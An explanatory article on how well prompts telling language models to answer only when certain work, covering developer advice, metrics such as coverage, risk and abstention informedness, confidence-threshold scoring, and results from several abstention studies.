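# Telling a language model to answer only when certain: how well the instruction works on questions it cannot answer

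## What the instruction asks and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces the words that its training has made most likely to come next, and these usually form an answer even when the model lacks the relevant information. Microsoft explains in its documentation on prompt engineering (wording a model's input) that a model answers questions because answers normally follow questions, not because it has a separate question-answering routine. Researchers call false statements produced this way hallucinations. They are hard to catch because an invented date reads just like a real one.

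The way developers grade models makes the problem worse, because any scoreboard that counts only right answers rewards guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. A guess of 10 September has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty.

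The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, the text the model receives, telling it to decline when it does not know the answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, typically by saying "I don't know". It treats abstention as a matter of degree, so a reply that declines but then offers a guess is a partial abstention. Such replies are hard to score, because "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1912" can count as an abstention under one scoring rule and a wrong answer under another. The survey also covers refusals of harmful requests, which have little to do with certainty.

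### Five forms of abstention prompt

An abstention prompt is any prompt text meant to make a model abstain. The mildest form permits abstention: "If you don't know the answer, you may say so." An instruction is firmer: "Answer only if you are certain; otherwise reply 'I don't know'." A prompt may instead warn the model against errors, for instance with "A wrong answer is worse than no answer." Or it may set a confidence threshold, as in "Answer only if you are more than 75 per cent confident", sometimes with a scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer and takes away three for a wrong one.

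The remaining form shows the behaviour through few-shot examples, which are question-and-answer pairs placed before the real question. An abstention prompt might pair a question about the capital of France with "Paris", and one about the name of an obscure village's first postmaster with "I don't know". Microsoft notes that such examples affect only the current reply, so the model learns nothing lasting from them, despite the common label "few-shot learning".

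To follow any of these prompts well, a model needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and compare that estimate with a threshold. Only the prompt that gives a number states the threshold exactly. Permission to decline sets no threshold, and a warning raises it by an unstated amount. Few-shot examples imply one through the choice of questions that get "I don't know". A model that took "certain" literally would decline nearly everything, because almost no answer is certain in the strict sense. The writer has a lower threshold in mind, which the model has to guess.

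The model has to supply its own estimate of certainty, whatever form the instruction takes, and that estimate may be unreliable when put into words. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which models overstated their confidence when asked to express it, and one in which models tended not to express uncertainty even when their answers were wrong. If the estimate is poor, or has little influence on what the model writes, an abstention prompt can still make the model say "I don't know" more often, but it cannot reliably direct that response to the questions the model cannot answer.

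### What developers recommend

Developers mostly recommend giving the model permission to admit uncertainty. The first technique in Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a page in the current documentation for its Claude models, is to give Claude this permission explicitly. Anthropic says this "can drastically reduce false information" but gives no figure. The sample prompt asks Claude to analyze a report on a company acquisition and gives it a sentence to use if it is unsure or if the report lacks the necessary information.

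An older Anthropic page, *Minimizing hallucinations*, called the same technique "giving Claude an out" and illustrated it with a request for the capital of Burkina Faso. Claude surely knows that capital, so the example could show at most that the permission does no harm. The page also advised users to tell Claude to answer only if it is very confident. The current page keeps the permission but not this stricter advice.

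Microsoft likewise advises users of OpenAI's GPT models to give the model an "out", such as replying "not found" when a passage does not contain the answer. Its sample instructions for a tax assistant allow "I don't know" and "I'm not sure". Microsoft says only that an out "can sometimes be helpful". It also warns that an order such as "only write true facts" might not be enough, and suggests asking for citations as well. In a note at the top of the page, Microsoft says that none of these techniques apply to reasoning models, such as GPT-5, which work through a problem at length before replying.

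OpenAI's advice varies from one model to the next. Its *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* offers a block of prompt text that tells the model not to fabricate exact figures or references when it is uncertain. The block asks for hedged wording in such cases, but doesn't ask for a plain "I don't know". For extracting data from documents, the guide tells the model to leave a missing field empty instead of guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against unnecessary absolute rules and lists "only" among the words that older prompts overuse, which counts against "answer only if certain". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* has no advice on permitting "I don't know" and generally favours shorter prompts. Permitting the model to say "I don't know" is therefore standard advice at Anthropic and Microsoft, but not everywhere.

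### Four kinds of unknown question

An unknown question is one the model cannot answer correctly. This can happen for several reasons, and an abstention prompt may work for some of them but not others.

Nobody knows the answer to some questions, such as who will win an election thirty years from now. Wen and colleagues name two datasets of various kinds of unanswerable questions, SelfAware and Known Unknown Questions.

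Other questions rest on a false premise or ask about something that does not exist. One example is "In which year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Literature?", since her prizes were in physics and chemistry. The best reply corrects the mistake rather than just saying "I don't know", and the survey's list of abstention expressions includes replies that refute the query.

Another kind of unanswerable question asks about a supplied text that lacks the answer. Researchers can create as many of these as they need. SQuAD2, a reading-comprehension dataset, includes questions paired with passages that do not answer them. MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, includes versions with the paragraphs containing the supporting facts removed.

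Finally, the answer may exist, and many people may know it, but this model lacks it. Typical cases are the birthday of a minor politician and any event that happened after the developers stopped collecting training text.

Questions that fall outside a particular model's knowledge are the hardest to label. For the other kinds, a person can read the question and any accompanying passage and mark it unanswerable for every model. But whether a model has learned a particular birthday varies from model to model, and the only way to find out is to ask it. One attempt is not enough, because the reply may be wrong by a slip or right by luck. Researchers therefore tend to sample several replies, and must then decide how to label a question that the model gets right four times in ten.

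*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes collecting these labels as costly and points out that they are tied to the model checkpoint, the saved version of the model, used to produce them. The labels can therefore go out of date when the model changes. Dataset builders have tried to avoid this problem by asking about material too recent to appear in any model's training data. ElectionQA23 covers the 2023 elections, and PUQA covers that year's scientific literature. This worked for the models of the time, but a model trained on text from 2025 may well answer questions about the 2023 elections correctly.

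A second difficulty, mainly for the model, is that the wording of a question may not show whether the model can answer it. A question about the far future, or about a passage that plainly deals with something else, is visibly unanswerable. But a question about a minor politician's birthday looks just like one about a president's, so the model has to rely on whatever internal signal separates facts it has from facts it lacks. Much of the developers' advice concerns the easier case of information missing from a supplied text, as in Anthropic's acquisition report, Microsoft's "not found" and OpenAI's empty field. Success in that case is weak evidence that the instruction works on questions a model must answer from memory.

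### Coverage, risk and selection

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. With abstention prompt A, it abstains on 30 of them at random. With abstention prompt B, it also abstains on 30, but it would have got 25 of those wrong.

| | No abstention prompt | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 42 | 55 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 28 | 15 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 30 | 30 |
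| Coverage | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Risk | 40% | 40% | 21% |
| Hallucination rate | 40% | 28% | 15% |
| Abstention informedness (J) | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, which for prompt B is 15 out of 70. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions, including those the model abstains on. It equals coverage multiplied by risk.

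Prompt A lowers the hallucination rate from 40 to 28 per cent, but that figure alone is misleading, because the answers the model still gives are exactly as likely to be wrong as before. The model also abstains on 18 questions it would have answered correctly, which is called over-abstention. Prompt B causes only 5 such cases. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate "without improving a single decision".

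They argue that any single score over all questions must assign a value to an abstention, usually implicitly. Plain accuracy counts it as a wrong answer, and the hallucination rate counts it as a right one. A popular compromise subtracts the hallucination rate from accuracy, which places an abstention halfway between, but blind abstention can improve this score too. In the example, it lowers the score from 20 to 14 under prompt A. On a harder set of questions, where the model gets 30 right and 70 wrong, the same random withholding leaves 21 right and 49 wrong and raises the score from −40 to −28.

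Abstention informedness, or J, directly measures how well a model selects which questions to decline. It is the abstention rate on questions that call for abstention minus the rate on questions that do not. Under prompt A, the model abstains on 12 of the 40 questions it would have got wrong and 18 of the 60 it would have got right. Both rates are 30 per cent, so J is 0. Under prompt B, it abstains on 25 of the 40 and 5 of the 60, or 62.5 and 8.3 per cent, so J is 0.54. J would be 1 if the model declined all the questions it would miss and no others, and 0 if it declined every question, however low its hallucination rate.

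Wen and colleagues report the two halves of J as separate metrics, called abstention recall and over-conservativeness score. Their recall differs slightly because it also counts wrong answers to answerable questions against the model. The example has no such answers, since a question there calls for abstention exactly when the model would get it wrong, so subtracting the over-conservativeness score from the recall gives the same 0.54.

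The meaning of J depends on how a study decides which questions call for abstention. Researchers may base this on the model's own errors, as here, or take the labels from a dataset of unanswerable questions. With such a dataset, a high J can mean that the model has become good at recognizing questions about the far future, without meaning that it can identify which birthday questions it would answer correctly.

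Prompts A and B are easy to compare because both leave the model answering 70 questions. Real methods rarely answer the same number of questions, and when the numbers differ, even risk can mislead. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right, and another that answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent right. The first has a hallucination rate of 0.05 per cent against 8 per cent for the second, but the second answers 72 per cent of all questions correctly against 4.95 per cent for the first. We cannot tell from either figure which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99 per cent if it answered only the 5 per cent of questions on which it was most confident.

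The researchers compare risk at matched coverage, meaning that both methods answer the same share of questions. This is straightforward if one method is a filter outside the model that withholds answers whose confidence score falls below a cut-off, because the researchers can move the cut-off until the filter lets through as many answers as the other method gives. A prompt has no such cut-off. Each wording yields one level of coverage, so the other method has to be adjusted to match it. Even at matched coverage, a method may have lower risk for more than one reason, because it can change the answers themselves as well as which ones it withholds.

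### What the prompt competes with

Researchers usually include an abstention prompt in an experiment as the baseline for methods that take more work or compute. Those methods change the model or intervene while it runs.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, changing its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. To teach a model to abstain, researchers can ask it questions, replace its wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know", and train it on the result. Wen and colleagues report that this improves abstention but can also make models too conservative.

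Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on a broad collection of requests paired with suitable replies, after which the model tends to carry out a request instead of merely continuing the text. Abstention prompts depend on this training, because a model without it would just continue the text after "answer only if you are certain", perhaps with more exam rules.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. Researchers add a fixed vector to the activations, often the average difference between the activations on questions the model declined and those on questions it answered. They can adjust how much the model abstains by scaling the vector.

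## Theory: when abstaining pays, and what happens when the threshold is a number

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* proposes adding a sentence to every test question that states a confidence threshold t and the scoring. It calls this threshold an explicit confidence target. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. Under this scoring, a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its probability of being correct is above t. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, used similar penalties, and candidates could read the scoring before deciding whether to guess.

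### The penalty formula

Write c for the probability that the model's answer is right. On average, answering earns

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t).

Putting both terms over 1 − t gives a numerator of c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. Since 1 − t is positive, the result is positive exactly when c is greater than t. Abstaining always scores zero, so answering is better when c is above t and worse when c is below t.

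A model with a 0.8 chance of being right should answer at t = 0.75 but abstain at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75 the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, so answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and the average score falls to 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0.

Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that OpenAI's 2025 text misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. This matters to anyone copying the wording into a prompt, because a penalty of 2 puts the break-even point at two thirds. A model that was 70 per cent sure would then gain by answering, although under the same prompt it should abstain.

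Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which replaces the penalty for wrong answers with a reward for abstaining. They chose this form because it is easier to understand. Abstaining scores t, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. Answering scores c on average, so it again scores better than abstaining only when c exceeds t. Plain accuracy corresponds to t = 0, and accuracy minus the hallucination rate corresponds to t = 0.5.

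A model that follows the rule must show two patterns that researchers can check without seeing its probabilities. First, its coverage cannot rise as t rises. Second, if its probabilities are accurate, more than a share t of its answers will be right, because it answers only when its chance of being right is above t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) defines success by the second pattern. This is a weaker requirement than the rule itself, because a model could answer every question, even when it was guessing, and still meet a target of 0.75 if the questions were easy enough.

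### What "only when certain" asks for

"Answer only when certain" does not specify a threshold t, but taken literally it puts t close to 1. The penalty for a wrong answer is 99 points at t = 0.99 and grows without limit as t approaches 1. Suppose a user would accept t = 0.5 and asks 100 questions, each of which the model has a 0.8 chance of getting right. Answering them all would earn about 60 points on that user's scale, while a model that took the instruction literally would abstain on every question and earn none.

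Some prompts push even harder towards t = 1. The prompts in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) tell the model to choose "I don't know" at "the slightest suspicion" that it lacks the answer. A harsher version tells it to answer only questions it is "super confident" about and adds that mistakes will send the user to prison.

When the instruction gives no threshold, real models apply very different ones. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain and gave them PopQA, a set of factual questions weighted towards obscure subjects. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70 per cent, GPT-5 mini 29 per cent and Llama-3-8B 0.2 per cent. Without the instruction, all three answered nearly everything. Differences in what the models learned may explain part of the spread, but they can hardly explain why Llama answered only 0.2 per cent.

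Models can also make the opposite mistake and guess despite the instruction. OpenAI describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and requesting a reply only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates. This example covers only one question.

### What obeying a number takes

To follow a stated t, a model needs an internal signal that tends to be stronger when its answer is right than when it is wrong. It also needs to convert that signal into an accurate probability. If only 60 per cent of the answers it rates at 0.8 are right, it will answer too often at t = 0.75. Finally, its choice to answer or abstain must depend on how that probability compares with t.

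A model's confidence signal and the scale that maps it to probabilities can fail separately. With a good signal but no scale, a model told to decline doubtful questions could pick the right ones, but it could not tell a threshold of 0.75 from one of 0.9. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that internal confidence influences abstention, but this does not mean that a model will follow a numerical threshold in the prompt.

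Moon adds a simpler requirement, that the model must treat abstaining as an available reply. A prompt can meet it by stating the words to use or by showing them in an example. The prompt in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) states the threshold to two decimal places and gives the same two examples at every threshold. One asks for the capital of France and is answered "Paris". The other asks for a number that an unnamed person privately chose yesterday and is answered "IDK". The examples teach the model how to abstain, but a model would give these same replies at t = 0.5 and at t = 0.99, so it has to work out from the stated threshold alone how confident it must be to answer.

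### Large models move the right way, but not far enough

Kalai and colleagues appended the reward version of the rule to 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA, using thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. Each model abstained more as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 0.5, every model scored higher when told the rule than when the researchers applied the same penalty without announcing it. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22, while Gemini 3 Pro gained only 0.03.

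At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four models scored below zero, the score for declining every question. The average score equals coverage times (accuracy on the answered questions − t)/(1 − t), so a negative score means that accuracy on the answered questions was below the threshold. The models had become more cautious, but not enough. This could happen if their confidence was poorly calibrated, or if it had too little influence on whether they answered.

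Other studies find responses that are harder to reconcile with the rule. Kumaran and colleagues gave several models 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions and told them to rate their confidence privately and answer only if it was above a given percentage. By Moon's account, abstention rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions when the threshold was 10 per cent. Even a blind guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right, so it should have answered every question. Gemma 3 27B, given the same prompt, abstained too rarely. It declined under 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent, and only 34.4 per cent above that. The researchers had a model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose one for Gemma. This helps an experiment on abstention, but it also means that the same threshold had different effects depending on the wording.

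In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told models the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal on multiple-choice questions, and asked them to score as high as possible. The prompt gave no confidence threshold, so the models had to work it out themselves. In two settings a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4 or 8. In the other two a right answer earns 4 or 8 and a wrong one loses 1. If refusing scores zero, the break-even probabilities are 0.8 and 0.89 in the harsh settings, and 0.2 and 0.11 in the lenient ones, where even a blind guess among four options has a positive expected score. Moon reports that the frontier models refused more as the penalty grew but still strayed from the best policy. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision on its own, or split it into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected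 score. This suggests that the models' difficulty with the single prompt was partly in connecting the steps, since they could do each one when led through them.

Two other studies found that models responded even less to stated payoffs. According to Moon, RiskEval, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), found that abstention stayed nearly flat across stated penalties, although the models' scores improved when the researchers applied a threshold to their verbal confidence afterwards. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt states penalties. The SimpleQA results do not support a claim that strong, at least for the four models tested. Using penalties rather than rewards probably does not explain the difference, because Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance in a small side test that used penalties. Differences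 in the models and questions are more likely causes. Whether abstaining earns anything at all may also matter more than the exact payoffs, which is how Moon reads Zong and colleagues' results.

### Small open models hardly react to the number

Moon's own experiment distinguishes models' responses to the threshold from their responses to the wording around it. The main set is 12 checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three stages of training in four open model families. Moon asked each checkpoint 500 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The prompts gave the rule from the *Nature* paper, for example "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", followed by the credit for abstaining. A second version of each prompt added one line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

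Without any rule, the 12 checkpoints answered 96 per cent of the questions on average. The table shows the percentage of questions answered when the prompt stated a threshold. The named models are the released versions, and the last two come from another set that Moon tested.

| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | With "I abstain" line, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
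| OLMo 3 7B | 20 | 30 | 32 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 95 | 94 | 95 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 92 | 96 | 97 | 18 | 24 | 22 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 88 | 90 | 92 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 76 | 80 | 81 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 68 | 71 | 50 | 51 | 50 |
| Phi-4 14B | 83 | 84 | 86 | 62 | 60 | 59 |

Under the rule alone, the main checkpoints answered slightly more questions as the threshold became stricter, when they should have answered fewer. Some declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one. Moon found such reversals on 13.5 per cent of questions on average, and on up to 40 per cent for one checkpoint. A model that followed the rule and had fixed beliefs about its answers could not produce these reversals, though the stated threshold might itself change those beliefs.

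The "I abstain" line cut mean coverage at t = 0.75 from 80 to 9 per cent, while raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed it by less than one point. Coverage of 7 per cent leaves little room to fall, but coverage also changed little for Mistral and Phi-4, which had plenty of room.

Coverage changed when the same threshold of 0.75 was worded differently. It was 76 per cent when Moon expressed the rule as point penalties, and 90 per cent when the prompt told the models to answer only if more than 75 per cent sure and otherwise to abstain. The second wording is the closest of these to the plain instruction. Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold at all, lowered coverage more than either, to 45 per cent.

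All 12 checkpoints scored below zero under the rule alone at t = 0.75, partly because they are small models facing hard questions. When Moon told them never to abstain, they answered only 35 to 61 per cent correctly. Moon tested only short factual questions and open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the results should not be generalized to frontier models, which did abstain more at higher thresholds in Kalai and colleagues' test.

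### Supplying the signal and the scale

A model might ignore the threshold t because it has no usable probability to compare with it. Moon tested this with a prompt that supplied the probability. On 50 questions, the prompt showed a checkpoint its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the rule and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignores the threshold) to 1 (follows it exactly), the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. They barely used the threshold even when given the probability, which suggests that they don't connect the two when deciding whether to answer. The test is less conclusive for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which gave their own estimate about as much weight as the stated one.

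When Moon removed the question and posed only the abstract choice, the average rose to 0.18. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better even with the question present, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. Yet raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions, with the "I abstain" line in place, by only about three points. They could compare two numbers in the prompt but did not apply the comparison to their own uncertainty.

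Moon made coverage fall as the threshold t rose by filtering answers outside the model. Moon asked each checkpoint in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, took the probability it gave to "True", and rescaled that probability using questions with known answers. The filter then withheld every answer whose rescaled probability did not exceed t. Coverage fell from 46 per cent at t = 0.5 to 17 at 0.75 and 4 at 0.9, while accuracy on the remaining answers rose from 71 to 82 to 89 per cent. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7 to 9 per cent of questions at every threshold and got 81 to 84 per cent of those right. At matched coverage, Moon detected no clear difference in how well the two methods chose questions. So with the line, the models did answer questions they tended to get right, but they answered about the same small share whatever value of t the prompt gave.

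The scale is unreliable even when it is set outside the model. When Moon did the rescaling on TriviaQA and applied the filter to PopQA, the system answered 29 per cent of questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than if it had declined them all.

### Why training with the number in the prompt first failed

If prompting doesn't make a model's behaviour depend on t, training might. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a method called Explicit Risk Thresholding. During reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its replies, they put a random t in each prompt and set the penalty for an error to t/(1−t). The trained model's hallucination rate still hardly varied with t.

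He and colleagues trace the failure to the algorithm, which samples a group of replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half of a group is right and half wrong, these steps turn the rewards into +1 and −1 whether the penalty was 0.11 or 9. The size of the penalty affects the result only when a group includes right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare, so the normalized rewards almost never depended on the number in the prompt.

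He and colleagues removed the division, kept very large penalties from dominating the training, and trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Over eight benchmarks, average coverage fell from about 81 per cent at t = 0.1 to about 51 per cent at t = 0.9, while accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. A version they rewarded only for correct answers behaved almost identically at every t. Even the model trained with penalties fell well short of the 90 per cent accuracy target at t = 0.9.

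## Experiments that change only the wording of the prompt

Most people who write an abstention prompt don't specify a numerical level of certainty. They add a sentence such as "say 'I don't know' if you are unsure", and perhaps make it sterner when the model keeps making up answers. To measure its effect, researchers can ask the same model the same questions several times, changing only that sentence. Apart from random variation between runs, any difference in the replies then comes from the wording.

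### A clause and a harsher clause

*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* introduced Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions: 900 about Carnatic music (the classical music of southern India), 1,000 from PopQA, and 1,000 from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Each question has four answers and a fifth option, "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of the questions, the researchers replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, which made the fifth option correct.

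Six models received every question in three versions. The standard version shows the fifth option without comment. The "abstain" version adds a warning that wrong answers can have "extreme negative impacts" and tells the model to pick the fifth option if it has the slightest suspicion that it does not know the answer or that the right answer is missing. The "extreme abstain" version threatens the user with prison. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and newer ones have long since replaced them, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern is still instructive.

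On the Carnatic questions, GPT-4 Turbo declined 32.8 per cent of the unanswerable questions under the standard version, 50.8 per cent under the abstain clause and 62.2 per cent under the extreme clause. Its accuracy on the answerable half fell from 48.0 to 42.6 to 38.4 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed much less, declining 0.6, 10.2 and 7.1 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers do not report how often each model declined an answerable question, but this can be calculated from their other figures. Half the questions are answerable and half are not, so the overall abstention rate is the average of the rates on the two halves. The rate on answerable questions is therefore twice the overall rate minus the rate on unanswerable ones. For GPT-4 Turbo under the standard version, that is 2 × 20.3 − 32.8, or 7.8 per cent.

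| GPT-4 Turbo, Carnatic questions (%) | Standard | Abstain | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable half: declined | 32.8 | 50.8 | 62.2 |
| Answerable half: right | 48.0 | 42.6 | 38.4 |
| Answerable half: wrong | 44 | 40 | 31 |
| Answerable half: declined | 8 | 17 | 31 |

Abstention informedness, J, is the difference between the two "declined" rows. It rose from 0.25 to 0.34 under the abstain clause and fell to 0.31 under the extreme one. The same calculation gives less consistent results for other models and question sets.

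| J | Standard | Abstain | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnatic: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Carnatic: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Carnatic: Mistral 7B | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| MMLU: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| MMLU: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| MMLU: Mistral 7B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| PopQA: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| PopQA: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
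| PopQA: Mistral 7B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The abstain clause improved selection in all nine rows, so it did more than make the models decline at random. The gain ranged from 0.02 to 0.45, and the harsher clause beat the milder one in only three rows. The researchers suggest that smaller models struggle with the extreme clause because it is long and complicated. GPT-3.5 Turbo's result on PopQA fits that explanation, since the threat of prison left it about as careless as it was with no clause.

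Mistral 7B did the opposite on the same questions, abstaining less under the extreme clause even though that clause seems stricter. It declined half of the answerable questions under the abstain clause but only 13 per cent under the extreme clause, which is why its J was higher under the extreme clause.

### Missing options and missing knowledge

On Abstain-QA, J also depends on how a model interprets the fifth option, which combines "None of the above" with "I don't know". The first is correct when the model can answer the question and its answer isn't listed. The second is the honest reply when the model can't answer, but the scoring counts it as an error whenever the right answer is listed. A model that couldn't answer any question about Carnatic music and always chose this option would score a J of 0.

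The answerable half of the table gives a cleaner test, because declining those questions helps only if the model would otherwise have been wrong. When the abstain clause replaced the standard version, GPT-4 Turbo's right answers fell by 5.4 points and its wrong answers by 4.0. If it had withheld answers at random, they would have fallen by about 4.9 and 4.5. Of the answerable questions it attempted, it got 52 per cent right under the standard version, 51 under the abstain clause and about 55 under the extreme one. So the clauses helped GPT-4 Turbo notice missing options but did little to make it withhold wrong answers.

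Two sample unanswerable questions in the paper list the same raga (a melodic scale) twice among the four candidates. If that is common in the Carnatic set, a model could spot some of the altered questions without knowing any music.

The researchers also combined the clauses with an instruction to think step by step. With that instruction and no clause about abstaining, GPT-4 Turbo declined 67 per cent of the unanswerable Carnatic questions, twice its earlier rate. But it also declined 40 per cent of the answerable ones, up from 8, so J rose only from 0.25 to 0.27. On MMLU the instruction raised J from 0.24 to 0.35, and to 0.51 with the abstain clause added, while accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly. Many MMLU questions can be answered by reasoning, so the model could work out the answer and check whether it was among the options, but it could not work out the name of a raga it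 had never learned.

### Forcing a guess after "I don't know"

Zong and colleagues avoided the problem of missing options by using only questions that have an answer. To learn whether the model would have got a declined question right, they made it guess. Their prompt tells the model, "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'" It then asks for a best possible guess in the same reply. Saying "I don't know" counts as an abstention even though a guess follows. They considered an abstention good if the guess was wrong and over-abstention if it was right.

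Having the model answer even after it writes "I don't know" gives J directly from the model's own errors, but it also makes the prompt unlike the ones developers recommend. The model gives up nothing by abstaining, so the test may produce more abstention than the same instruction would in ordinary use.

In the main test, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the three models whose coverage differed so widely under the plain instruction, replied once to each of 14,267 PopQA questions. The next table converts the published coverage and error rates into right and wrong answers per 100 questions. "Confidence ranking" means the researchers asked for a confidence figure with every answer or guess, sorted the replies by that figure, and kept only the top share. "Full I-CALM prompt" is the researchers' own prompt, which asks for confidence, states the points for each outcome and lists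 five principles of honest communication.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini: no instruction | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini: plain instruction | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| GPT-5 mini: confidence ranking | 38 | 18 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini: full I-CALM prompt | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini: no instruction | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini: plain instruction | 48 | 23 | 30 |
| Gemini: confidence ranking | 47 | 23 | 29 |
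| Gemini: full I-CALM prompt | 48 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B: no instruction | 31 | 66 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B: plain instruction | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B: confidence ranking | 19 | 26 | 55 |
| Llama 3 8B: full I-CALM prompt | 22 | 23 | 55 |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to 99 or 101.)

The plain instruction clearly made GPT-5 mini and Gemini cut wrong answers more than right ones. GPT-5 mini gave 45 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones, although it had started with nearly equal numbers of each. Gemini gave 21 fewer wrong answers and 8 fewer right ones. Llama stopped answering, even though about 30 of its 100 candidate answers were right when the researchers collected them with the confidence prompt.

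Zong and colleagues set the cut-off for the confidence ranking so that its coverage equalled that of the full I-CALM prompt. Only for Gemini does this coverage also match that of the plain instruction, at 70.6 against 70.4 per cent, and the risks there were almost the same, at 33.0 and 32.5 per cent. For Gemini, then, the one-sentence instruction selected which questions to answer about as well as an external filter with a confidence figure for every answer.

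For GPT-5 mini, the table compares the plain instruction at 29 per cent coverage with the ranking at 56 per cent, so neither the risk nor J allows a fair comparison. J is 0.35 for the plain instruction and 0.48 for the ranking, but the highest possible J depends on coverage. GPT-5 mini could get about 48 of every 100 questions right under the plain instruction. If it answers only 29, it must withhold at least 19 of those 48, so J cannot exceed 0.60. At 56 per cent coverage, the maximum is about 0.8.

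Another experiment in the paper allows a closer comparison. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini a prompt that asked for its confidence and announced how answers would be scored, then discarded every answer below a confidence cut-off. One cut-off left answers to 27 per cent of the questions, and 18 per cent of those answers were wrong. With the plain instruction, the model answered 29 per cent of the questions, and 22 per cent of those answers were wrong. The two experiments used different prompts, so the gap of four percentage points is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that GPT-5 mini's stated confidence was a somewhat better guide to whether its answer was right than its decision to say "I don't know".

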